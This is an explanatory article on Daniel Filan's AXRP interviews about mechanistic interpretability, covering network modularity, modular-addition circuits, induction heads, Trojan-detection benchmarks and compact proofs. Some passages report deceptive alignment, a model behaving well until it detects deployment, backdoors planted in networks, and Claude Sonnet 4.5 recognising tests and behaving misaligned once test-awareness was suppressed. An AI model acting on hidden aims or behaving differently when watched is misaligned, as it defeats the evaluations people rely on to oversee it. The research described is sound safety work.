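# Daniel Filan's AXRP interviews on mechanistic interpretability with Neel Nanda, Stephen Casper, Jason Gross and Lee Sharkey

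## What did Daniel Filan bring to these interviews?

Daniel Filan hosts AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, a series of long technical interviews about research that might reduce existential risk from artificial intelligence. He uses "existential risk" to mean the risk that AI permanently and severely limits what humanity can become. He launched the podcast in December 2020 as a doctoral candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). He completed his doctorate in computer science in 2024, and has worked as a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and then on risk assessment at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. By June 2026 he had left METR, whose page *Daniel Filan* lists him as former technical staff. Four AXRP episodes concern mechanistic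 interpretability, the attempt to use a trained neural network's parameters and internal values to work out which algorithms it has learned. In February 2023, Neel Nanda discussed the circuits he had helped to find in language models and in small networks. In May 2023, Stephen Casper argued that the field should produce tools for finding and fixing faults. In March 2025, Jason Gross proposed grading explanations of a network by the proofs they make possible. In June 2025, Lee Sharkey presented a way to split a network's parameters into simpler components.

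### Networks and their parts

A neural network computes in layers of neurons. A neuron typically multiplies each value it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are the weights and a few other numbers, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the activations, the internal values the network computes, vary with the input.

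A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a vertical edge in a picture or the fact that a text is in French. It often corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space rather than a single neuron. Part of the reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. These features interfere with each other to some extent, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable task. Researchers have worked out many of the known circuits in toy models, which are small networks trained on an artificial task so that people can study their workings in full.

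Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens it has access to, then brings over information from them in proportion to those weights.

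Anyone who wants to study a trained network part by part must first find the parts, because its circuits aren't marked. Filan's own research was about finding these parts automatically.

### Looking for modules in the weights

Modularity is the degree to which a network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. Nobody designs ordinary networks to be modular. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) asked whether training makes them modular anyway. They looked for modularity in the weights, without running the networks on any data.

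Their method first turns the network into a graph. Each neuron becomes a node, and two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. Excitatory and inhibitory connections of equal strength are therefore treated the same. In convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, each node is a whole channel (the output of one filter).

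The team then divided the neurons into groups. Finding the best possible division is computationally intractable for graphs of this size, so they used spectral clustering, which solves an easier, relaxed version of the problem. The algorithm uses certain eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edge weights to give each neuron a short list of coordinates, then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. Strongly connected neurons tend to get similar coordinates.

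The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores the result. Define a group's volume as the sum, over its neurons, of all the edge weight attached to each. For every group, divide the weight of the edges that leave it by its volume, then add up the results:

n-cut = (weight leaving group 1) / (volume of group 1) + … + (weight leaving group k) / (volume of group k)

Suppose a graph has two groups of neurons. The edges within each group have a total weight of 9, and the edges between the groups have a total weight of 2. Each group's volume is 9 + 9 + 2 = 20, because an internal edge touches two neurons in the group and so counts twice. The n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.1, which is the probability that a randomly chosen piece of the edge weight attached to a randomly chosen group belongs to an edge leading out of that group. A lower score means the groups are more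 cleanly separated.

A score on its own is hard to judge, because any unevenness in the weights makes a graph somewhat easier to divide. The team therefore made 50 shuffled versions of each trained network by randomly rearranging the weights within each layer, then clustered and scored each version. If the trained network scores lower than its shuffled versions, its score depends on how the weights are arranged and not just on their sizes.

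The main experiments used 12 groups. Dividing a graph at random into 12 equal groups would give an n-cut of about 11. The team trained small convolutional networks and multi-layer perceptrons (the plainest kind of network, here with four hidden layers of 256 neurons) on pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of clothing. They also trained a deeper convolutional network of the VGG family on CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes. In particular, they varied the use of dropout, which silences neurons at random during training, and pruning, which here removed 90% of the weights. They included pruning because pressure to save connections may be what makes biological systems modular.

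| Network and data | Dropout | Pruning | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, digits | no | no | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, digits | yes | no | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, digits | no | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, digits | yes | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | yes | yes | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
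| VGG, CIFAR-10 | yes | no | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | yes | yes | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Pruning the perceptrons lowers their score a good deal, but it lowers the score of the shuffled networks almost as much, so most of the drop comes from having fewer connections. Dropout, by contrast, widens the gap between the trained network and its shuffled versions, from 0.30 to 0.90 in the pruned perceptrons.

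The gaps are statistically significant but not large. Dividing by 12 shows that about 70% of the edge weight in the pruned perceptrons with dropout leads out of its group, compared with 77% after shuffling. In the pruned VGG networks with dropout, the figures are 53% and 66%. All of these shares are far above the one tenth in the tidy example.

The effect isn't universal either. No pruned small convolutional network beat its shuffles under any training regime. An L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero during training, left pruned perceptrons on the digits far less clusterable than their shuffles (10.06 against 2.72). The perceptron results held up with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but with only 2 groups no network beat its shuffles. Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles,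 though sometimes only slightly. ResNet-50, for example, scored 4.125 against its shuffles' average of 4.185.

Further experiments tested where the structure comes from. Perceptrons trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels could not learn the labels, and none was more clusterable than its shuffles. When the team cut the set to 3,000 images and trained for longer, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised all the labels and were more clusterable than their shuffles. So the structure comes with learning, not just from running the training algorithm. Filan and his co-authors guessed that it reflects parts of the network computing different things independently, and one test supported this. Networks that had to add two digits shown side by side in an image were more clusterable relative to their shuffles than networks that saw two digits of the same class and only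 had to name it. But another test counted against the guess. Networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines might have used separate regions for the two, but they were no easier to divide than networks trained on the lines alone.

The team could also produce clusters on purpose by strengthening the weights inside randomly chosen groups before training. This lowered the score of pruned perceptrons trained on the digits from 8.88 to 5.75 with practically no loss of accuracy, but it had much less effect in convolutional networks.

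### Do the groups do anything?

A low n-cut describes only how a network is wired. In the worked example, the score would be 0.2 whether each group did one understandable job, several unrelated jobs, or half of a job it shared with the other group. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up on which Casper was again a lead author, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tried to learn what clusters do by removing them and seeing what broke.

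They split each cluster by layer, set every weight into or out of the neurons in one part to zero, and measured how much accuracy fell on test images. For comparison, they removed 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer. They tested clusters found from weights and clusters found from correlations between activations.

One of their statistics rises when unusually many clusters do more damage if removed than random sets of neurons do. It would be 0.98 by chance, and it ranged from 1.10 to 2.54 in the networks they tested this way. A separate measure compares the typical cluster with the average random set, where 1 means no difference and 1.05 means roughly 10% more damage. It ranged from 1.06 to 1.21 in VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, but from 0.68 to 0.96 in the CIFAR-10 networks and from 0.93 to 0.98 in ResNet-18. In the networks that scored below 1, clustering therefore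 found some groups whose removal does serious damage, but also many whose removal does less damage than removing a random set of neurons.

If a cluster specialised in recognising trucks, removing it should hurt performance on trucks more than on other classes. Hod and colleagues found almost no sign of this, and removing a cluster often spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing random neurons did. But they also found that a single artificial image could usually excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the cluster's neurons respond to related things in the input. This result varied with how they grouped the neurons. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the typical score on this test was 1.38 when they grouped neurons layer by layer from activations, but 0.87 when they used the method closest to Filan's original, grouping neurons from weights across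 the whole network.

The method cannot identify what a group does or how groups relate to one another. Hod and colleagues recommend using it to pick out sets of neurons that deserve a closer look, and the results support that use but not much more.

### Why he looked for modules, and what he made of them later

In his doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) traces the work to a worry about goal misgeneralisation. Two networks can behave identically in training but competently pursue different goals once circumstances change. A harmless case is an agent that learns to go to where an object always stood in training, and keeps going there after someone moves the object. The catastrophic case is a system that behaves well until it detects that it has been deployed. Such networks cannot be distinguished by their behaviour in training, so Filan wanted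 a model of the computation inside them.

He takes two pictures of that computation from a standard textbook on deep learning. In one, layers represent features that people would recognise, first edges, then corners, then parts of objects. In the other, a network is a computer program with many steps, and some of its internal values may be more like counters or pointers than descriptions of the input. Filan favours the second picture and says he means to cast "some suspicion" on the first. This view leads him to modularity, because programmers understand a large program one module at a time, and networks have far too many neurons for anyone to inspect each one.

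The dissertation also describes an experiment that made him more suspicious. He and other colleagues trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun, a video game in which a character must reach a coin. The networks predicted well on ordinary frames, but they also predicted high rewards for random pixels. Linear probes, simple models that estimate a quantity from a network's activations, recovered the distance to the coin poorly, with about two thirds of the error of blind guessing. Filan concluded that the assumption behind such tools, that networks represent comprehensible features linearly, is probably wrong, and that "a new way of thinking is needed". One game is limited evidence for so broad a conclusion, because a network may represent distance badly and other things well. Filan himself calls the chapter a case study.

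He is just as guarded about his own clusters, writing that they play some functional role but that it is unclear what that role is. His experiments covered only image classifiers, and he does not think it is obvious how to turn an attention layer into a graph. He also doubts that single neurons are the right nodes. As an alternative, he considers the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

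Filan also questioned sparse autoencoders a year later, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. He objected that everyone treats them as normal, though they can have about as many parameters as the network they explain and still need much less data to train. "It's very mysterious to me," he said. It is easy to infer that this remark grew out of his older suspicion of features, but he did not mention his dissertation at that point.

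### His ties to the guests

Filan already knew Nanda and Casper. He introduced Nanda as a former research intern of his, and his dissertation thanks Nanda among those who overlapped with him at CHAI. He introduced Casper as a former intern of his at Berkeley, and Casper, explaining how he came to the subject, reminded Filan that they had worked on it together. Casper went on to say that interpretability, a field that included their joint papers, was not reliably producing tools for diagnosing and repairing models.

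Filan was Wilson Wu's research manager while Wu worked on a paper, co-written by Gross, about networks that learn group operations. Filan told Gross that much of the proof work had looked to him like tedious fiddling with matrices and error terms. Sharkey also appears in Filan's dissertation, as a co-author of one of the papers on goal misgeneralisation that Filan cites to explain why anyone should want to look inside a network.

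## Can people work out what a trained network computes?

In February 2023, Nanda told Filan that mechanistic interpretability is like recovering source code from a compiled program. A compiler turns readable code into machine instructions that run equally well but are very hard to follow. A network's parameters are similarly opaque, except that nobody wrote any source code. Nanda wanted to be able to understand a single finished network, however long that took.

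His main reason was similar to the worry in Filan's dissertation that a system's good behaviour may not show whether it has the aims its designers intended.

### What the work is for

Filan asked whether the aim was to inspect a particular model before its release or to build a general science of deep learning. Nanda leaned towards inspection. He wasn't sure that a better general science would reduce existential risk, and thought it might increase that risk. He thought inspection would be reasonably useful even if a team needed two years to search one model for signs of misalignment. A check that took a day would be more useful, and an automatic one could help alignment researchers test their own methods.

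Published findings might also speed up AI more than they make it safe. Nanda called this by far his strongest guess at how his work could do net harm. He suspected that a circuit he had helped to describe had already inspired a rival to the transformer. He was therefore wary of publishing anything closely tied to improving the largest models, and more relaxed about circuits in small ones. Filan pointed to scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation, as a precedent. He thought safety-minded researchers had done much of the early work, which others had mainly used to train better models. Nanda agreed that scaling laws may have done net harm, but thought the comparison weak, because they can't be used to tell whether a model is aligned and their use to AI companies was easier to foresee. Still, he said that if people come to understand networks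 as well as he hopes, they should be able to improve them too.

Filan and Nanda discussed which kinds of cognition researchers can hope to understand. Filan suggested a spectrum from perception, such as noticing that a text is in French, to reasoning, such as choosing a hypothesis for a proof by induction. Nanda added a third kind, the conversion of a model's conclusions into words, and said roughly that the field was good at perception and this last step but bad at the reasoning between them. Researchers start from things they understand, usually the input and output, and work inwards. Filan questioned whether outputs are so easy to understand. For example, a model that plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, may promise not to invade, and it isn't obvious what the promise means. Nanda replied that there is always a reason for an output. Filan pointed out that this is true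 of any activation. Nanda then narrowed his claim, saying that training directly rewards a link between each output value and a particular word but does not do this for internal values.

Nanda thought the way a network stores its information mattered even more. If only a few attention heads or neurons carry out a computation, people can find them. Superposition makes this much harder. He also thought researchers understood attention heads far better than neurons.

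### Induction heads

Filan also asked whether findings in small models hold in large ones. Nanda said there was little data, and his main evidence was the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. Suppose a passage mentions James Bond and the model has just read "James" again. An earlier head has copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Bond" contains the information that "James" came just before it. The induction head finds the position with that information and makes "Bond" a more likely next word. This usually takes two heads in different layers, because the second uses what the first copied.

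*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage, Nanda and others at the AI company Anthropic, credits these heads with much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use text far back in a prompt to predict what comes next. Nanda told Filan that the heads occur in every transformer the team had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. They form during a short stretch of training, as the model gets much better at in-context learning. Timing alone is weak evidence that the heads cause the improvement, but the team also altered the attention mechanism so that a single layer could do induction. One-layer models then became much better at in-context learning, and the abrupt change disappeared.

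Filan asked whether a paper with many arguments should convince him more than one with three. Nanda said it depends on how many assumptions the arguments share. He also admitted that the paper's sixth argument is only an extrapolation to large models from small ones, where the evidence is much stronger.

In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off every induction head in three models that had to learn artificial sequences from the prompt. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence, but all three models are smaller than the largest one in the 2022 study.

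Filan found it odd that induction heads form so suddenly, and thought something must trigger them. Nanda saved his answer for the discussion of grokking.

### Addition as rotation

Grokking is when a network suddenly improves on unseen examples long after it has memorised its training examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out to explain it. They trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, where it adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, making 40,000 passes (epochs) through this training set. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

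After studying the weights for a week and a half, Nanda worked out that the network represents numbers as rotations. Addition modulo 5 shows how this works. Each step of 1 is a fifth of a circle, or 72 degrees, so 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288. They sum to 504 degrees, or 144 after removing a full turn. That is two steps, so the answer is 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. If w is the size of one step, the embedding (a lookup table with an entry for each number) supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, a, and does the same for the second, b. The attention heads and neurons then combine them using two standard identities:

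cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, for each candidate answer c, the network rotates back by c steps and computes cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct candidate brings the angle back to zero, where the cosine has its maximum of 1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, a candidate that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five different step sizes, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. A wrong answer that comes close at one step size does badly at others. Two step sizes are enough to show this for 3 + 4 modulo 5:

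| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with steps of 72° | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with steps of 144° | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

To check this account, the team replaced parts of the network with the formulas the account predicts. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss (the error that training reduces) by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one key frequency from the output seriously harmed performance, but removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. The network works better without the parts the explanation leaves out, which is strong evidence for the explanation. Still,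 the other 79 neurons fit less well, and the predicted formula for the network's output scores explains only 95% of their variation.

Nanda told Filan that the neurons "spontaneously cluster" by frequency. Each cluster has an identifiable function, which Filan had struggled to show for the clusters in his own modularity papers. Filan didn't mention those papers in the interview.

### Three phases of training

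Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to find out what happens before the sudden improvement. They tracked excluded loss, which is the error on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies, and restricted loss, which is the error when only the key frequencies remain. Excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on those frequencies, and restricted loss falls as the rotation algorithm improves.

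For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorises. Excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is not yet using the key frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, in a phase the team calls circuit formation, training and test loss stay roughly flat, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall as the network gradually replaces its memorised answers with the rotation algorithm. In the cleanup phase, from 9,400 to 14,000, the network loses the rest of the memorised solution, which had been adding noise on unseen pairs, and test loss drops sharply.

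Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, seems to drive the change, because the rotation algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The team's networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

Filan asked why such gradual changes should end in a sudden one. Nanda stressed that the paper hadn't settled this, and offered guesses. Once the weight decay penalty on memorisation outweighs its benefit, removing some of it may speed up the removal of the rest. Or the parts of a circuit may reinforce each other, so that progress is slow while they are all weak and speeds up as they strengthen. He compared the second idea to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which many people take to mean that training finds a subnetwork that was there from the start. Filan objected that the original experiments showed only that certain subnetworks, trained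 alone from their original starting weights, learn faster than the full network, which is a much weaker claim. Nanda admitted that he hadn't properly read the lottery ticket paper when he first wrote up his own.

Filan also asked whether such measures could help people foresee a sudden new ability in a model. Nanda took the question as a criticism and accepted it. His team had no threshold at which to expect a change, and they had to understand the finished circuit before they could measure progress towards it.

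### From addition to other tasks

Nanda told Filan that he was mentoring a project to extend the algorithm to other group operations, such as combining permutations. The project became *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). He later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the paper's evidence had looked really good but wasn't conclusive, and that follow-up work had found errors in its account. Even for addition, one explanation may not cover every network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings lead to different circuits for the same task.

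Researchers have continued to find rotations in small networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric mechanism in a diffusion model (a type of network that generates images) trained on pictures of numbers.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) solves a harder puzzle, how networks multiply modulo a prime. They do it by adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, every non-zero number is a power of 2: 1 is 2⁰, 2 is 2¹, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³ (8 leaves a remainder of 3). Multiplying 3 by 4 means adding their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ is the same as 2¹, and the answer is 2. Researchers had been looking for patterns suited to adding the numbers themselves, so the networks seemed to use almost every frequency, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm.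 An analysis based on exponents again finds only a few frequencies.

### Where do hypotheses come from?

Explaining a network means proposing what it computes and then testing the proposal. In May 2023, Casper told Filan that the first step was the hard one. He thought testing was tractable, for example with causal scrubbing, a method for checking how closely a proposed computation matches the network's own. But he thought finding a good proposal was about as hard as program synthesis, the automatic writing of a program from a description of its task. Researchers had made progress by choosing very simple problems with easy hypotheses. The work on modular addition partly supports him. Nanda hadn't expected to find trigonometry and needed weeks to work it out, even though mathematicians understand the task completely. Nobody has a comparable theory of most things a language model does.

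Filan questioned the comparison between interpretability and program synthesis, because interpretability researchers have the weights of a network that already does the task. Casper agreed that this makes the problem more like translating between programming languages. Researchers can also use the task description and examples of the network's inputs and outputs. Casper knew of no proof that this information makes the problem easy, but he expected it to help in practice.

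Filan also suggested that partial knowledge could be useful. A type checker examines a program without running it and catches certain mistakes, such as adding a number to a word, but doesn't work out everything the program does. Casper liked the idea of a similar tool for networks, perhaps one that flags parts worth a closer look, but couldn't think of good examples. Filan didn't offer any either, although the clustering method the two had worked on is arguably close to one.

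### Building networks that are easier to understand

Filan then turned to Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem is no obstacle for an ordinary network with a finite set of inputs, because each run ends and someone could in principle try every input, though that would take far too long. Filan also cited a result that someone can plant a backdoor in a two-layer network so that finding it is as hard as a difficult problem in graph theory. Casper assumed that this applied only to people who can't see the weights, but Filan said it applies even to those who can. These are worst cases, and most networks may be much easier to understand. Filan concluded that people should build networks with helpful structure, and that they could use toy problems to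 learn which kinds of structure help.

Casper thought the AI safety community was neglecting such work. He brought up modularity as one of several properties that designers might combine, along with sparse connections and training on inputs designed to fool the network. Filan then gave the case against his own suggestion. Networks may perform so well because they have little built-in structure and can find their own during training. He cited the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods that make good use of more computation tend to beat those that rely on human design.

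Casper expected some loss of performance but hoped to find a "sweet spot", perhaps by combining techniques, which few people had tried. Filan's experiments with planted clusters offer limited support for this hope because they worked well only in perceptrons.

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes ways to give networks less freedom to memorise when they learn modular addition, by limiting the geometry of their internal representations or making them treat the two inputs interchangeably. The designers could choose these constraints because Nanda and others had already worked out the algorithm such networks use. But for most of what language models do, nobody knows which constraints to choose.

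### How Nanda changed his mind

At the end of the 2023 interview, Nanda brought up the objection that reverse engineering networks is hopeless. He called the project "completely doable", but accepted that researchers had chosen convenient examples and that their methods might fail beyond some level of difficulty. By his count, the field had three well-understood circuits in real language models, and he wanted at least 20.

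Nanda was less hopeful when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in July 2025. He said he had gone from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism", and no longer expected anyone to understand a model well enough to guarantee that it isn't deceptive. One reason was that models do many things at once. When a model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, it probably recalls the fact, but the word "Jordan" alone may also favour "basketball", as may the sport's popularity. A full explanation would have to include all these small influences, and whatever it left out could involve deception. Nanda still thought interpretability would help with safety, but he now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal", where he had once seen a low chance of something much bigger.

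His team explained its new approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025. Complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach to the team, partly because of superposition and partly because of self-repair in networks. Nanda had given Filan an example of self-repair in 2023. When researchers deleted an important attention head in GPT-2, another head took over its function, so the deleted head looked unimportant. The team also saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough to use at the frontier, which makes finding Casper's sweet spot there soon less likely.

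Nanda (2025) gives an example of useful partial understanding in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations while it ran. The model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The researchers didn't need to work out how the model recognises a test, and Nanda said ambitious reverse engineering had been no use for the task.

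One such success doesn't show that ambitious reverse engineering will fail, and Google DeepMind doesn't rule out that it could succeed with more time and investment. The team calls it one bet among several and wants people to judge it by what it helps them do rather than by how accurately it reconstructs a model's activations.

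## How can interpretability be tested?

Casper told Filan in May 2023 that he judged interpretability by whether it helps people find and fix faults. He accepted that basic discoveries have value, but he thought safety researchers were putting most of their effort into them and that powerful systems might arrive before the discoveries became useful. He also wanted a way to tell whether the field was making progress. A benchmark quickly shows which tools work, whereas nobody knows how useful an exploratory finding is until someone applies it.

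Casper cared most about faults that ordinary testing misses. He treated deceptive alignment, where a system hides aims its designers would reject, as an extreme case. For an engineer, he argued, the rarity of the input that triggers a fault matters more than whether the system hides the fault on purpose. He borrowed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's example of a system that misbehaves only once it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Testers would be very unlikely to come across that input, because RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number chosen for being so hard to factor.

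A Trojan is a hidden flaw that someone plants in a network so that a rare trigger in the input causes a chosen wrong output. Filan asked why Casper tested interpretability tools on Trojans rather than on, say, predicting how good a language model would be at maths. Casper's reasons were mostly practical. The experimenters know what they planted, so they can check the tools' answers, and they can choose any trigger. Finding a Trojan is also much like finding the accidental associations that networks learn from biased data.

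### Twelve planted flaws

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 Trojans in an image classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They trained it a little further on data in which a few images had a trigger and a wrong label. There were four Trojans of each type:

| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
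| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | With a smiley, any image becomes a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole image | With a jelly-bean texture, a piggy bank becomes a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | With a fork, any image becomes a "cicada" | 31–43% |

The team first tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. They ran the tools on images with patches and measured how well the highlighted area matched the patch. They compared the tools with an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

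Synthesis tools build inputs that push the network towards a chosen output, in the hope that the trigger will show up in them. They don't need an image that already contains the trigger. The team tested seven existing tools and two of their own by surveying 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine. Respondents picked each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single tool, they were right 49% of the time. Those who saw the pictures from all nine did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the tools helped much with the style Trojans.

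The most successful tools came from research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network. One adjusts an image generator until its pictures, pasted into other images, make the network commit the chosen mistake. Pictures designed to activate internal neurons linked to the wrong answer helped people less than pictures designed to activate the output itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so looking at a few separately mostly distracts.

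### Was it a fair test?

Filan doubted that either kind of tool suited the task. An attribution tool can reveal a Trojan only to someone who already has an image containing the trigger. Casper agreed and thought this was the more serious problem, because an engineer with such images could study them directly. Filan still found it embarrassing that the tools couldn't pick out a smiley pasted onto a photograph. Casper said the tools might still help settle legal questions, such as whether a hiring system had relied on an applicant's race.

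Filan imagined a classifier whose training data included many dogs and a few pictures of his own grinning face, also labelled "dog". A synthesis tool, searching for inputs the network calls a dog, would most naturally produce a dog rather than his face. Casper valued these tools because they need no data, but accepted that they could miss the worst flaws. The better ones rely on generators trained on ordinary images, which makes their pictures easier to recognise but makes the tools less suited to finding triggers unlike those images.

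Later results support Filan's objection but also show a way round it. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to beat the 49%. Entrants Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow found that their synthesis tool tended to favour a class's ordinary features over the Trojan. Jieun Yun and colleagues penalised their generator for producing anything that looked like the target class, and set a new record.

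Entrants could also try to name the triggers of four secret natural-feature Trojans without a list of options. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson both identified all four, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. But both methods compare the Trojaned network with a clean one, and someone looking for an unknown flaw in an ordinary network will rarely have a copy without that flaw. The entrants' methods still failed to reveal the style Trojans.

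Filan also asked how well planting the Trojans had worked. Casper said that the network had learned the natural-feature Trojans much less well than the others, and that the object detector used to find forks and other triggers in photographs was far from perfect. A tool might therefore miss one of these Trojans because the network had barely learned it. That can't explain the failures on style Trojans, whose triggers worked at least 82% of the time.

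Finally, Filan pointed out that the survey didn't explain to respondents how the tools worked, and that someone who knew the tools might get more out of the pictures. Casper agreed, and said the paper should list this as a limitation. One tool's picture of a fork looked like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes. Respondents chose "bowl", but Casper thought he would have recognised the stripes as the tines of a fork. He had shown a few pictures to Filan and others, who typically got about two out of four right, and he thought the survey results were probably a lower bound on how well people could do. But the survey was easier than real debugging in other ways, because the right answer was always among the eight options and planted associations tend to be unusually strong.

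None of these tools explains what algorithm a network has learned, so the benchmark can't show whether an explanation like Nanda's account of modular addition is right.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross's test is for explanations of that kind. If people understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. Gross came to the idea from software verification, where he had helped verify encryption code used for HTTPS, the protocol for secure web pages.

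The proof establishes a lower bound on the network's accuracy, for example that it is right on at least 95% of inputs. Gross grades the explanation by how close the bound comes to the true accuracy and how much computation it takes to check the proof. The time spent finding the explanation doesn't count. Someone with no understanding of an accurate network can prove its exact accuracy by running it on every input, prove about 50% by running it on half of them, or prove 0% by doing nothing. A good explanation should allow a better bound for the same amount of computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes a good explanation of a network, treats the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

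Filan asked whether the proofs were the goal or only the measure. Gross said they began as the goal but became the measure because proofs about networks are so hard to get. He also wanted a measure that an AI system doing interpretability couldn't easily game. For instance, OpenAI had used one GPT model to label another's neurons, and Gross found it hard to tell how much to trust the labels.

Filan asked Gross why causal scrubbing wasn't enough. Gross replied that "the whole network" counts as a perfect explanation under that method. Rewarding short descriptions doesn't solve the problem. If a network always finds the largest of several numbers, "it computes the maximum" is short and correct but leaves out how the network does it. A compact proof has to shorten the computation itself, over all the inputs, which takes more than knowing the answers.

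### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on about the simplest transformers possible, with one layer and one attention head. They trained 151 of them on max-of-k, the task of outputting the largest of k numbers. Here k was four, and the numbers ranged from 0 to 63.

The trained networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. If the inputs are 10, 12, 30 and 31, the 31 gets about 77% of the attention and the 30 gets nearly all the rest.

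A brute-force proof checks all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs of four numbers. This takes about a minute, but each extra number multiplies the work by 64. Gross estimated that a proof for 20 numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

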